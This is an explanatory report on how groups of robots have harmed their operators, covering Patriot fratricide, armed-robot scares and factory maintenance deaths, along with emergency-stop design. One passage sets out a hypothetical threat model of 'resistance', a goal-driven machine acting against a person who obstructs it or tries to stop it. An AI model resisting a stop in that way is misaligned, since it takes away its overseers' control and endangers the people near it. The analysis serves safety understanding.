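# When groups of robots harm the people who run them: cases, causes and emergency shutdown

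## What is a multi-robot system, and what can it mean for one to turn on its operators?

A multi-robot system consists of two or more robots that share a task, a space, a controller or a communication network. Factories, warehouses, drone-show companies, taxi services and armed forces run them, and some of these systems have seriously injured or killed people. The people at risk are operators, who run, supervise, maintain or work alongside the robots, and bystanders, meaning everyone else, such as spectators at a drone show or passengers in a robotaxi.

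Safety engineers can treat a group of robots as a single machine. *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard on machine design from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), counts several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to function as a whole. Robotics researchers look more closely at how the robots interact. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a warehouse example to distinguish three terms that the field often mixes up. Robots that only cooperate share the goal of clearing the floor, but each chooses a package independently, so two may set off for the same one. If they also coordinate, they broadcast their choices, so one robot's decision changes what the others do. Collaboration adds joint work, such as carrying a load that no single robot could move. Tighter coupling makes the group faster or stronger,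 but it also allows one wrong message to send several robots to the wrong place.

Groups also differ in where decisions are made. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) contrasts centralised systems, where one controller decides for every robot, with decentralised systems, where each robot acts on local information. Most working systems combine the two approaches.

### A factory cell, a drone show and a robotaxi fleet

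A robot cell is a workspace that contains robots, usually behind a fence. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the standard for industrial robot cells, defines a robot as the moving arm, its control and the means to program it. Several arms may work on one car body, each following its own task program. A person starts and stops the work from a control station, or teaches an arm new movements with a hand-held unit. Between those interventions, the arms respond to signals from one another, so an arm may start moving because its neighbour has finished, without anyone touching a control. *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, a chapter from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), counts the communications for sequencing and monitoring as part of the robot system.

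In a drone show, people make nearly all the decisions before take-off. *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a show with 500 small drones over a lake in Orlando, Florida. One remote pilot was in command. The crew laid the drones out in a grid, checked that the software on all the show computers matched, and connected the drones over Wi-Fi. A launch file held the final flight paths, and a single reboot put the whole fleet into "show ready" mode. The NTSB calls the group a swarm, but the drones followed a central plan. During the flight, the pilot watched them by eye and monitored their data at a ground control station.

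In a robotaxi fleet, each car makes most of its own moment-to-moment driving decisions. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, operates several thousand cars, according to Tangermann's *It Turns Out Waymos Are Being Controlled by Workers in the Philippines*, whose title claims more than the article supports. When the driving software meets an unusual situation, it can send a request to a remote agent, who looks through the car's cameras and may propose a lane or a path. The software can reject the advice, and it does the steering throughout. Waymo told a US senator that about 70 such agents are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). There are therefore dozens of cars per agent, and Waymo says its agents do not watch the cars continuously. Only a separate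 team in the United States can move a stopped car remotely, at 3 km/h, and Waymo says it has never done so outside training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, allowing them as a last resort to drive a car directly at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

What the machines have in common varies as much as the chain of command:

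| | Factory cell | Drone show | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | One enclosed floor area, which workers enter for repairs | One block of air near an audience | Public streets, with the cars spread across a city |
| Software | Task programs timed to fit together | One file of flight paths | The same driving software in every car |
| Network | Signals between controllers | Wi-Fi from the show computers | A data link to remote staff |
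| Power | Often a common electrical supply | A battery in each drone | A battery in each car |

Robotaxis with separate batteries can still depend on the same outside systems. A large power cut in San Francisco left numerous robotaxis standing in busy streets, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*. SlashGear infers that the fleet relies on a robust internet connection. The simultaneous halt at least suggests that the cars depended on something outside themselves.

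### The basic vocabulary of machine safety

A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hot stove ring is a hazard even when the kitchen is empty, but the risk depends on how likely someone is to touch it and how severe the burn would be. An industrial arm is likewise a hazard, however well its program runs.

A fault is a machine's inability to perform as required because of its internal state. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the 2010 standard, distinguishes a fault from a failure, the event that causes it. If a car's brake light burns out, the burning out is a failure, and the car then has a fault until the light is replaced. Errors of specification or design also count as faults, so a robot can be faulty when it leaves the factory.

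A machine's safe state is the condition it should enter when something fails, and this depends on its surroundings. A driver whose engine overheats at home can switch it off, but on a motorway the driver should first reach the hard shoulder.

In a common-cause failure, one fault or error disables or misdirects several machines together. If two alarm clocks are plugged into the same socket, for example, a power cut stops both. ISO notes that this possibility makes redundancy, the use of spare components as backup, less effective. It is the central difficulty for a group of robots, because the shared file or network that makes the group easy to run can also carry an error to every member.

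Discussions of robot safety distinguish emergency stops from protective stops. A person starts an emergency stop with a single action to avert or reduce a danger, for example by pressing the red button at the foot of an escalator. *Safety of machinery* (2015), ISO's standard on emergency stops, requires the stop to override all other operations and stay in effect until a person deliberately resets it. The machine's own safety system starts a protective stop without a human decision, as when a lift door halts because a hand has broken its light beam. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a safety device in a robot cell can detect a person entering the workspace and stop the robot.

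Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system or cell to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Having both makes sense because a sensor can miss a person, and a button is useless if nobody sees the danger in time or the person in danger cannot reach it. ISO therefore treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards, and forbids designers from using it to replace them.

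### Four meanings of "turning on the operators"

Turning on people usually means attacking them deliberately. With robots, the phrase can cover four different kinds of event, and a defence against one may give no protection against another.

The simplest kind is an accidental strike, in which a machine with no target moves and hits somebody in its way. An OSHA presentation lists an accident in which a robot completed an automated cycle and pinned an employee between itself and a guardrail. Nothing in the description suggests that the employee's presence prompted the movement. Such an accident doesn't require a fault. ISO points out that a start during the normal sequence of an automatic cycle is intended, but can still surprise the operator. This can easily happen in a cell with several arms, because an arm waiting for its neighbour looks the same as one that is switched off.

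Workplaces guard against accidental strikes by keeping people away from moving machinery. During production, a fence separates them, and an interlock prevents hazardous motion while the gate is open. During maintenance, workers use lockout, which means cutting the machine's energy and locking it off so that nobody can restart it. In the United States, employers' duties to take these precautions come from general safety law. OSHA's *Robotics* states that the agency has no specific standards for the robotics industry and instead lists its rules on hazardous energy and machine guarding.

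Fratricide, a weapon's attack on its own side, is different because the weapon has a target. Its sensors have detected something real, but the system or its crew has misidentified it. A fence is no help against a machine built to hit things at a distance. Prevention requires better identification, limits on where and when the weapon may fire, and enough time and information for a person to withhold fire. ISO excludes military uses from its rules for industrial robots, so they offer no guidance here. If a gun fires because a part has jammed, and the rounds hit whoever is standing there, the event has more in common with the case of the worker at the guardrail than with fratricide.

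In an intrusion, the robots' sensors and motors may all work perfectly, but the wrong person is giving the commands. ISO observes that a cybersecurity breach introduces no new hazards but can set off hazardous events. An arm under an intruder's control can crush a person, though no harder than it could before. The defence is therefore to control access, so that the machine acts only on commands from authorised people, and to keep a means of stopping it that the intruder cannot disable. An intrusion can do more harm in a group, because a network that lets one pilot reboot 500 drones could let an intruder reach all of them too.

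The remaining possibility is resistance, in which a machine acts against a person because that person obstructs its goal. This requires a machine that selects actions by their expected results and whose calculations represent the person, or the person's ability to stop it, as an obstacle. Better identification and passwords would not prevent the harm, because the machine has identified the person correctly and nobody has broken in. The risk depends on the goal that designers gave the machine or that training produced, whether the system has anything to gain by avoiding a stop, and whether the stop works independently of the system's own decisions.

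Resistance is also the easiest of the four to see mistakenly in an event that had another cause. Karam and colleagues concede that even their definition of cooperation imposes a notion of "intention" on engineered systems, where the word has no settled meaning. ISO now lists the unintended self-evolving behaviour of artificial intelligence among the reasons a machine may malfunction, but learning software can develop dangerous movements without having a goal that involves people, so its presence does not establish intention. To establish resistance, an investigator would need evidence that the machine acted as it did because of the obstruction and would have acted otherwise without it.

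The categories can overlap. An intruder who feeds a weapon false identities would cause fratricide through an intrusion, and the weapon's owner would need defences against both.

### How much weight a claim can carry

Accounts of robot accidents differ greatly in reliability. Official investigators' findings are the most reliable, because investigators can examine the wreckage, read the machine's logs and question the people involved, and they normally have no financial stake in the answer. Claims in a lawsuit come next. They must be specific enough for the other side to dispute, but one party writes them in order to win, and they are unproven until a court has tested them. First press reports are the least reliable about causes, because reporters must write them before anyone has taken the machines apart.

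Two days after the Orlando drone show, ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida* reported that drones had collided and fallen, that a seven-year-old boy had needed surgery, and that the Federal Aviation Administration was investigating, but the cause was not yet known. The NTSB later described specific errors in the preparation of the flight, but marked every page of its report as preliminary and subject to change. Its staff did not travel to the scene, and they relied partly on what the pilot and the operating company told them. A preliminary report of this kind is stronger evidence than a lawsuit but weaker than a final report.

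Companies' descriptions of their own systems need similar care. Waymo knows better than anyone what its remote staff do, but it also has an interest in how lawmakers see them. Tesla cited trade secrets when it declined to disclose how often its staff take over a car, according to Futurism. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues in the same article that companies have an incentive to withhold such figures because the figures would show how limited the cars are.

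A fleet with no recorded injuries may be safe, or it may just be new, small or lucky. ISO tells designers not to assume the risk is low just because there is no accident history.

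## Why have automated weapons killed people on their own side?

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. These are the best-documented cases of friendly fire by an automated weapon, but the Army's inquiry reports are still classified. Public knowledge of the shootdowns comes from official summaries and from researchers who read the reports or interviewed the people involved.

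Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Each battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several launchers, and it reports to a battalion headquarters. Because the launchers share one controller, a single wrong classification by the computer can cause any of them to launch a missile.

### How a radar track becomes a target

Patriot's radar measures an object's position repeatedly, and the computer combines the measurements into a track showing its speed, height and course. The software compares the track with stored descriptions of threats and puts a matching symbol on the crew's screen. In 2003 it mistook friendly aircraft for tactical ballistic missiles, which follow an arc and fall on troops or towns, and for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals and so endanger the battery and its crew.

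The battery can also check whether an aircraft is friendly. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio signal, and a device on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's device may be broken. Patriot's software still treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the first loss.

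In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot missile system launches nothing until a crew member authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless a crew member stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He thinks Safeguard's logic is a poor fit for the lower atmosphere, where friendly aircraft are common and tracks are often ambiguous. The Army first told units not to use the automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew too fast for a person to control each step. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army came home confident in the system.

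### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two British Tornado bombers were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent, at nearly 18,000 feet, and its flight path matched the Patriot air defence software's description of an anti-radiation missile. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. Their missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

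The British board of inquiry found that the crew had obeyed the rules, but that the rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. It also criticised the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because the programmers had tried to cover every such missile in the world. The board thought the programmers should have fitted the criteria to the weapons that Iraq was known to have. The crew's training was also too generic, and it gave little practice in recognising false alarms. The board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its path would have changed and the software would have reclassified it.

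The Tornado's IFF device should have prevented this. Ground staff had tested its encrypted channel, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches during the flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the device answered any signal during the mission. It concluded that the device had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the cockpit might have shown no warning. Crews had procedures for flying home without IFF, but they could use them only if they knew it had failed.

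Coalition aircraft also carried an unencrypted channel, Mode 1, as a second means of identification, but the battery could not use it because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that this might explain the missing codes, and that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. If so, one late shipment weakened two safeguards that should have been independent, as in a common-cause failure. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that Mode 4 was then the battery's only source of identification. Mode 1 might not have saved the aircraft either, since a power failure could have disabled both channels.

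The Ministry of Defence describes the battery as operating autonomously, meaning that it was working without its normal link to headquarters. People in the control station launched the missile.

Other units had radars too, but they could not correct the mistake. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot, radar planes and the Navy's Aegis warships lacked the links to share their data and the means to match one sensor's tracks with another's. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion, and even that was sometimes weak. The Tornado followed the published height and speed for its approach, but the air route planners had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account when writing the procedure.

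### The F-16 that fired on a battery

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar, the same type of weapon the first battery had mistaken the Tornado for. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

The Defense Science Board describes the target as a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". A specialist in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* thought the pilot knew that a missile radar was tracking him but perhaps not whose it was, and judged that he did the right thing. The soldiers at the battery could have died because their own radar had tracked a friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, reports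 that pilots already feared flying in airspace that Patriots covered, because the radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready status. Hawley understands this as an attempt to give officers a second look before a launch.

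On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18 fighters were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the command centre marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile, and its crew judged that it was heading for them and the troops they were protecting. According to a US Central Command summary described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made all three groups of operators increasingly confident that the track was a missile. A Patriot missile then destroyed one of the fighters and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

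Agreement between two radars is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. *Machine Failing* describes how Patriot radars close together and following the same aircraft could interfere with each other and produce "ghost tracks", false tracks that looked like ballistic missiles. If that happened here, the second battery's report came from the same interference as the first and added almost no evidence. Neighbouring units, which could not contradict the error in the Tornado's case, confirmed it in this one.

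The public accounts disagree about whether the launch was intentional. According to the Central Command summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. Both accounts may describe the same order, since Hawley considers the order to bring the launchers to ready equivalent to an order to engage.

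The accounts also differ on whether the radar track came from a real object. According to the summary, the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that interference had created a track with no object behind it. In his account, the interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the supposed target and, with no ballistic missile to detect, picked up the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Hawley's version is more convincing because he led the Army laboratory's study of the two incidents, which drew on the inquiry documents and on interviews, and because the summary doesn't explain how a fighter could resemble a much faster missile. However, he published it 14 years after the event, and outsiders cannot check it against the classified reports.

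### One error in 20,000 flights, or one in six shots

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by single aircraft) during the 30 days of the campaign. Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in the same period. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, confirms the nine missile engagements. It lists 11 engagements by US units, of which nine were successful engagements of missiles and two were fratricides.

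The system wrongly engaged friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, or once in every 20,500. But those two errors were 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. The system could be right about nearly every friendly aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of its shots, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

The relation can be written as a fraction. Let F be the number of friendly sorties and f the chance that a sortie leads to a wrong engagement. Let E be the number of enemy missiles and d the chance that the system engages one. Then

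share of wrong engagements = fF / (fF + dE).

With F = 41,000, f = 1/20,500, E = 9 and d = 1, the share of wrong engagements is 2 / (2 + 9), or 18 per cent. Had Iraq launched 900 such missiles, the same error rate per sortie would have produced two wrong engagements in 902, or about 0.2 per cent. Patriot's automatic operation was meant for a heavy missile attack, according to the Defense Science Board, and 900 missiles would have been close to that. In the actual war, there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. To cut the share of wrong engagements to 1 per cent, the designers would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties, about 22 times lower than the actual rate.

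The 11 engagements can also be divided by the kind of threat that the software reported:

| Group | Wrong engagements | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All friendly sorties (41,000) | 2 | 1 in 20,500 |
| All engagements by US units (11) | 2 | 18% |
| Engagements of supposed ballistic missiles (10) | 1 | 10% |
| Engagements of supposed anti-radiation missiles (1) | 1 | 100% |

The last row is based on a single case, but it supports the British board's complaint about broad criteria. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* gives Central Command's list of the weapons Iraq launched, which includes no anti-radiation missiles. If the list is complete, every alarm for such a missile was false, however accurately the software measured the tracks.

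Two events out of 11 are too few to give a precise rate, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. The engagements also don't show how often the screens were wrong, because crews did not fire at everything they saw. Central Command told Arms Control Today that crews chose not to fire at six more Iraqi missiles, based on where they would land. Nobody has published a count of false tracks, but a journalist whose account appears in the AI Incident Database saw false missile tracks on Patriot screens, and remembered a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, running into a command post to shout that the operators should not shoot.

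Two in 11 engagements is a better measure of how often Patriot shot at its own side than the figure in *Machine Failing*, which is three in 12, or 25 per cent. That figure includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot crew did not fire.

### Why the crews believed the screen

Hawley describes a Patriot culture that rewarded crews for reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Such trust is an example of automation bias, a tendency to rely on an automated system more than its record justifies. Operators with this bias look less carefully for signs of error and tend to do what the system recommends.

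The problem began well before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix this in later software. The people who wrote the training were not told about it, so crews were not taught to watch for it. Crews' exercises were mostly rote drills, which made them fast at routines but gave them little practice with ambiguous tracks. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Meanwhile, each addition to the software shifted the crew's job from operating the weapon towards supervising a computer, and the Army did not adapt its training or staffing to match.

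Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, had asked for the study because he was worried about "lack of vigilance" among operators. Hawley's team found a vigilance problem, but warned against blaming the crews too much, because they had done what their superiors had taught them. *Machine Failing* goes further and mainly blames the way the US military buys software. Contractors settled the design first and let soldiers try the system near the end, when changes were expensive. IFF had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that this had never led to a proper fix.

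Two well-known theories of accidents would explain the losses differently. According to the first, complex systems whose parts react quickly on one another will sometimes fail in ways that nobody can foresee. Ghost tracks fit this theory fairly well. According to the second, an organisation can run dangerous technology safely if it has experienced staff and learns from its failures, and the Patriot units plainly fell short of that. *Machine Failing* accepts part of each theory, but argues that the identification problems were known and that even experienced operators would have had little time or information to override the computer. This argument is strong for the Tornado because of the known test results, but weaker for the F/A-18, where the standby procedure was only days old and the fatal confusion was about what that procedure would do.

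### Can a person correct the machine in a minute?

The Defense Science Board recommended that operators take more part in a battery's decisions and have more control over them. However, a person was already involved in each of the 2003 losses. The battery crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves. In the F/A-18's case, commanders had added a human decision only days earlier, and according to Hawley, that decision set off the launch.

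A person's approval improves on the software's answer only if the person has time to act and either has other information or can interpret the same information better. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide. They could see a symbol and an unanswered IFF signal, both of which wrongly suggested a threat. With the normal data link, they might have learned that a friendly aircraft was approaching the air base. Better training might have taught them that descending aircraft could trigger this alarm and that Iraq was unlikely to be the source of a real one. With that information and training, a minute might have been enough. Waiting would also have been sensible, given how remote the threat was.

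Crews have less room for caution against a real ballistic missile, because hesitation may let it through. Hawley considers these engagements too complex and too fast for a person to control directly. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force insisted on such control. It withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own permission for every shot. This would have protected aircraft, but permission could often have come too late to stop a missile. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

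People also struggle to supervise automated weapons. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The operator must stay alert through long quiet periods, know what is happening in the surrounding airspace, and then decide at once whether the computer has made one of its rare mistakes. Hawley argues that in many cases it is unreasonable to expect people to do this reliably. He also argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules require. The Army has since added oversight to the chain of decisions and taught operators to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley still thought the training was too short.

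US policy allows different amounts of human control. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The directive also requires a system to complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

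This rule makes sense for a weapon that has lost its target or strayed outside its area, but it depends on the system detecting that something is wrong. Patriot's software had no sign of a problem when it classified the Tornado, because the track met the criteria and the IFF signal went unanswered. The rule is more likely to have helped in the F/A-18 case, if Hawley is right that the interceptor found no ballistic missile where one should have been. A design that compared the object in front of the seeker with the one on the original track might have caught the difference. There would have been almost no time for an operator to decide, however, so the weapon would have had to abort by itself.

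Crews have since made a similar mistake when real attacks were frequent. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. Nobody died. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, people on the ship mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ships' IFF and their data link with the aircraft had been failing for weeks, and that the strike group had done almost nothing about the IFF. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft in the region more than 200 times since October 2023, so the crew had more reason than the Patriot crews to expect a missile. But they also lacked the working IFF and shared data they needed to recognise approaching aircraft as friendly.

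### Lohatlha, SWORDS and the trouble with early explanations

In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured others during a South African army exercise at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. According to the board of inquiry, a mechanical part had broken, which would make the strike an accident and not the result of an identification error. The gun was of a type that a computer could aim. Early reports raised the possibility of a software fault, and retellings described the gun as a robot cannon that had turned on its crew.

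A dispute followed over the weapon's lack of end-stops, physical blocks that limit how far a gun can swing. An end-stop can hold back the barrels whether a broken part or bad software causes the unwanted movement, but it must be strong enough to stop the gun, and it protects only people outside the permitted arc. The army later inspected its other guns of the same type. The inspection was necessary regardless of how the dispute was resolved, because a part that is badly designed or made in one gun is likely to be weak in the others.

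In 2007, the US Army sent three SWORDS, small tracked robots with machine guns, to Iraq. The following year, reports spread that they had aimed at American soldiers and that the Army had withdrawn them for that reason. The reports grew from an Army official's remark that a gun had moved when it was not supposed to. The maker, Foster-Miller, denied that a robot had ever turned its weapon on US troops. It acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the robots went to Iraq. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a robot standing on a steep slope during a test shut down its overheating motor and slid downhill.

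This account comes from the maker, Foster-Miller, which had a commercial interest in presenting the faults as minor and already solved. Still, the explanation is specific and fits the design, since a soldier aimed and fired the gun by remote control. An armed robot that moves without a command is dangerous even if nobody is in its sights, but neither the Army official's remark nor the maker's account contains any evidence that a robot chose a soldier as a target. Public interest in machines that rebel also helped to spread a later story, since retracted, about a drone that killed its operator.

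Early official statements can also be misleading. On 2 March 2026, during US operations against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said that the cause was under investigation. Many readers would take "air defences" to mean ground-based missile batteries such as Patriot. Later press reports suggested that a Kuwaiti fighter jet had fired the missiles, but officials had not confirmed this, according to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, a list that includes reports from September 2026, still relies on Central Command's March statement. No official finding on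 the cause appears to be public, and until one is, the three aircraft should not be counted as losses to automated weapons.

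## How do factory robots kill the people who maintain them?

Factory robots kill people by accidentally hitting them. In the United States, the victim has usually entered the robot's space to do maintenance. In several of the best-documented cases, the machine had stopped, then started again while the worker was within reach.

### What the death and injury records show

The main count of US deaths comes from Layne (2023), *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*. Larry Layne worked at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency. He used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a government record of deaths from injury at work that includes a short account of each accident. He searched it for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot had played a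 part. He found 41 deaths in 26 years.

In 32 of the 41 deaths (78 per cent), a robot struck the person while moving under its own power. In 24 (58.5 per cent), someone was doing maintenance on the robot at the time. The accounts describe the task in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of the 17 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Workers usually do these jobs because something has already stopped the machine.

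Both the total and the maintenance share are probably too low. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne could find a death only if the account contained one of his search terms. He would have missed an account that mentioned only a "manipulator" or a machine. He also could not count a death as a maintenance death unless the account mentioned maintenance. The accounts grew more detailed, and the share that mentioned maintenance rose from 8 of 19 deaths in 1992–2004 to 16 of 22 in 2005–2017. Layne thinks better records may explain the rise, in which case the later figure, 73 per cent, is closer to the truth. He did not categorise deaths by the number of robots present, so his count does not show how many people died in cells with several robots.

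The number of deaths stayed roughly level while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 at the start of the period to 400,000 at the end. The average robot may therefore have become less dangerous, but worldwide installations don't reliably show how many Americans work within reach of a robot.

The newest large study, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), covers injuries. It found 1,076 claims, 85 per cent of which involved no more than medical care or a week off work. Claims fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years, and the researchers suggest that newer safety standards may have helped. That is possible, but the study counted total claims, not claims per robot or per hour worked. It also left out employers that insure themselves, an option open to companies with strong finances. Most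 of the deaths Layne found were at large employers, so the Ohio data may be weakest where fatal accidents are most common.

Only one of the Ohio claims led to death benefits, so the study provides little evidence about how robots kill. It does show that switching a robot off does not remove every danger. The robot had power in 522 of the claims and no power in 202, and the records were unclear about whether it had power in the rest. Nearly a third of all the claims were for overexertion or falls, which a motionless robot can also cause.

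### Why a halted robot is not a safe one

Fixing a stopped robot can set it moving again. A robot's program may require certain conditions to be met before the next movement. After one weld, for example, an arm may have to wait until a sensor detects that the next part is in place. If dust covers the sensor, the arm stands still, although its program is running and its motors may have power. When a worker goes in and wipes the sensor, the sensor detects the part and the arm makes its next movement with the worker beside it.

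A driverless forklift killed a man at a water-bottling company in Washington State in 2015. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues report in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* that the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm after its sensors detected an obstruction. Investigators believe that the victim, a 45-year-old dock coordinator, tried to pull away some plastic that had caught on the raised forks. He was probably bending or kneeling beneath them, where the sensors could not detect him. When the plastic came free, the forklift resumed work and the forks came down on him.

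The forklift had made a protective stop, which ended automatically when the path was clear. This is convenient when a pedestrian has walked past, but dangerous when someone is removing the obstruction by hand. The manufacturer told users to engage the emergency stop first so that the vehicle would not restart by itself.

In other cases a colleague restarts the machine. On 2 December 2024, an 18-year-old entered a robot enclosure to work on a sensor, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, an article on a workplace-safety website. Sensors at the entrance stopped the robot as he went in. While he was cleaning, a coworker who did not know he was there closed the door and reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him. The entrance sensors could not keep the robot stopped after the reset.

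From outside the fence, a stationary robot looks much the same in each of these conditions:

| Condition of the robot | What can make it move |
|---|---|
| Its program is waiting for a signal | The signal, which may come from a sensor or from another robot |
| A gate interlock or entrance sensor has halted it | A reset by someone who thinks the cell is empty |
| Workers have cut its energy and locked it off | Only stored energy, such as trapped air pressure or the weight of a raised arm |

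An emergency stop also doesn't prevent a restart, because anyone who can reach the controls may be able to reset it. Only lockout lets the person inside decide when the machine can start.

### Regina Elsea and the missing locks

On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, was among those who tried to fix it. She had worked there for about three months, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016) identifies her as a temporary worker. Suresh and colleagues traced 114 of the Ohio claims to temporary employment agencies, and 98 of these involved people working in manufacturing.

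Ajin had a written procedure for entering a robot cell, described in *Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA* from the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' challenges to federal safety citations. Workers first had to put the robots in manual mode at the control panel, then open a gate whose interlock deactivated the robots in the cell. Each person then had to hang a personal lock on the gate, even if others had already hung theirs. The gate could not close until everyone had come out and removed their locks, so a colleague at the controls could not restart the robots while someone was inside, even if the colleague did not know about them. One such lock would have prevented the coworker in the 2024 case from closing the door.

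On the day of the accident, several employees and two supervisors entered the cell without placing any locks. Elsea followed them in. She was standing about 45 centimetres from her supervisor when a robot arm started and crushed her against another machine. She died the next morning. The facts Ajin later admitted do not include what triggered the arm.

A security camera had recorded people entering and leaving cells without using locks for more than an hour, while supervisors watched and did the same. Managers had known about the problem for at least 20 months. In October 2014 the general manager for human resources wrote to other managers that some of them condoned the practice. The safety manager raised it again in November 2015 and warned in May 2016, about six weeks before the accident, that nobody was strictly enforcing the rule on locks.

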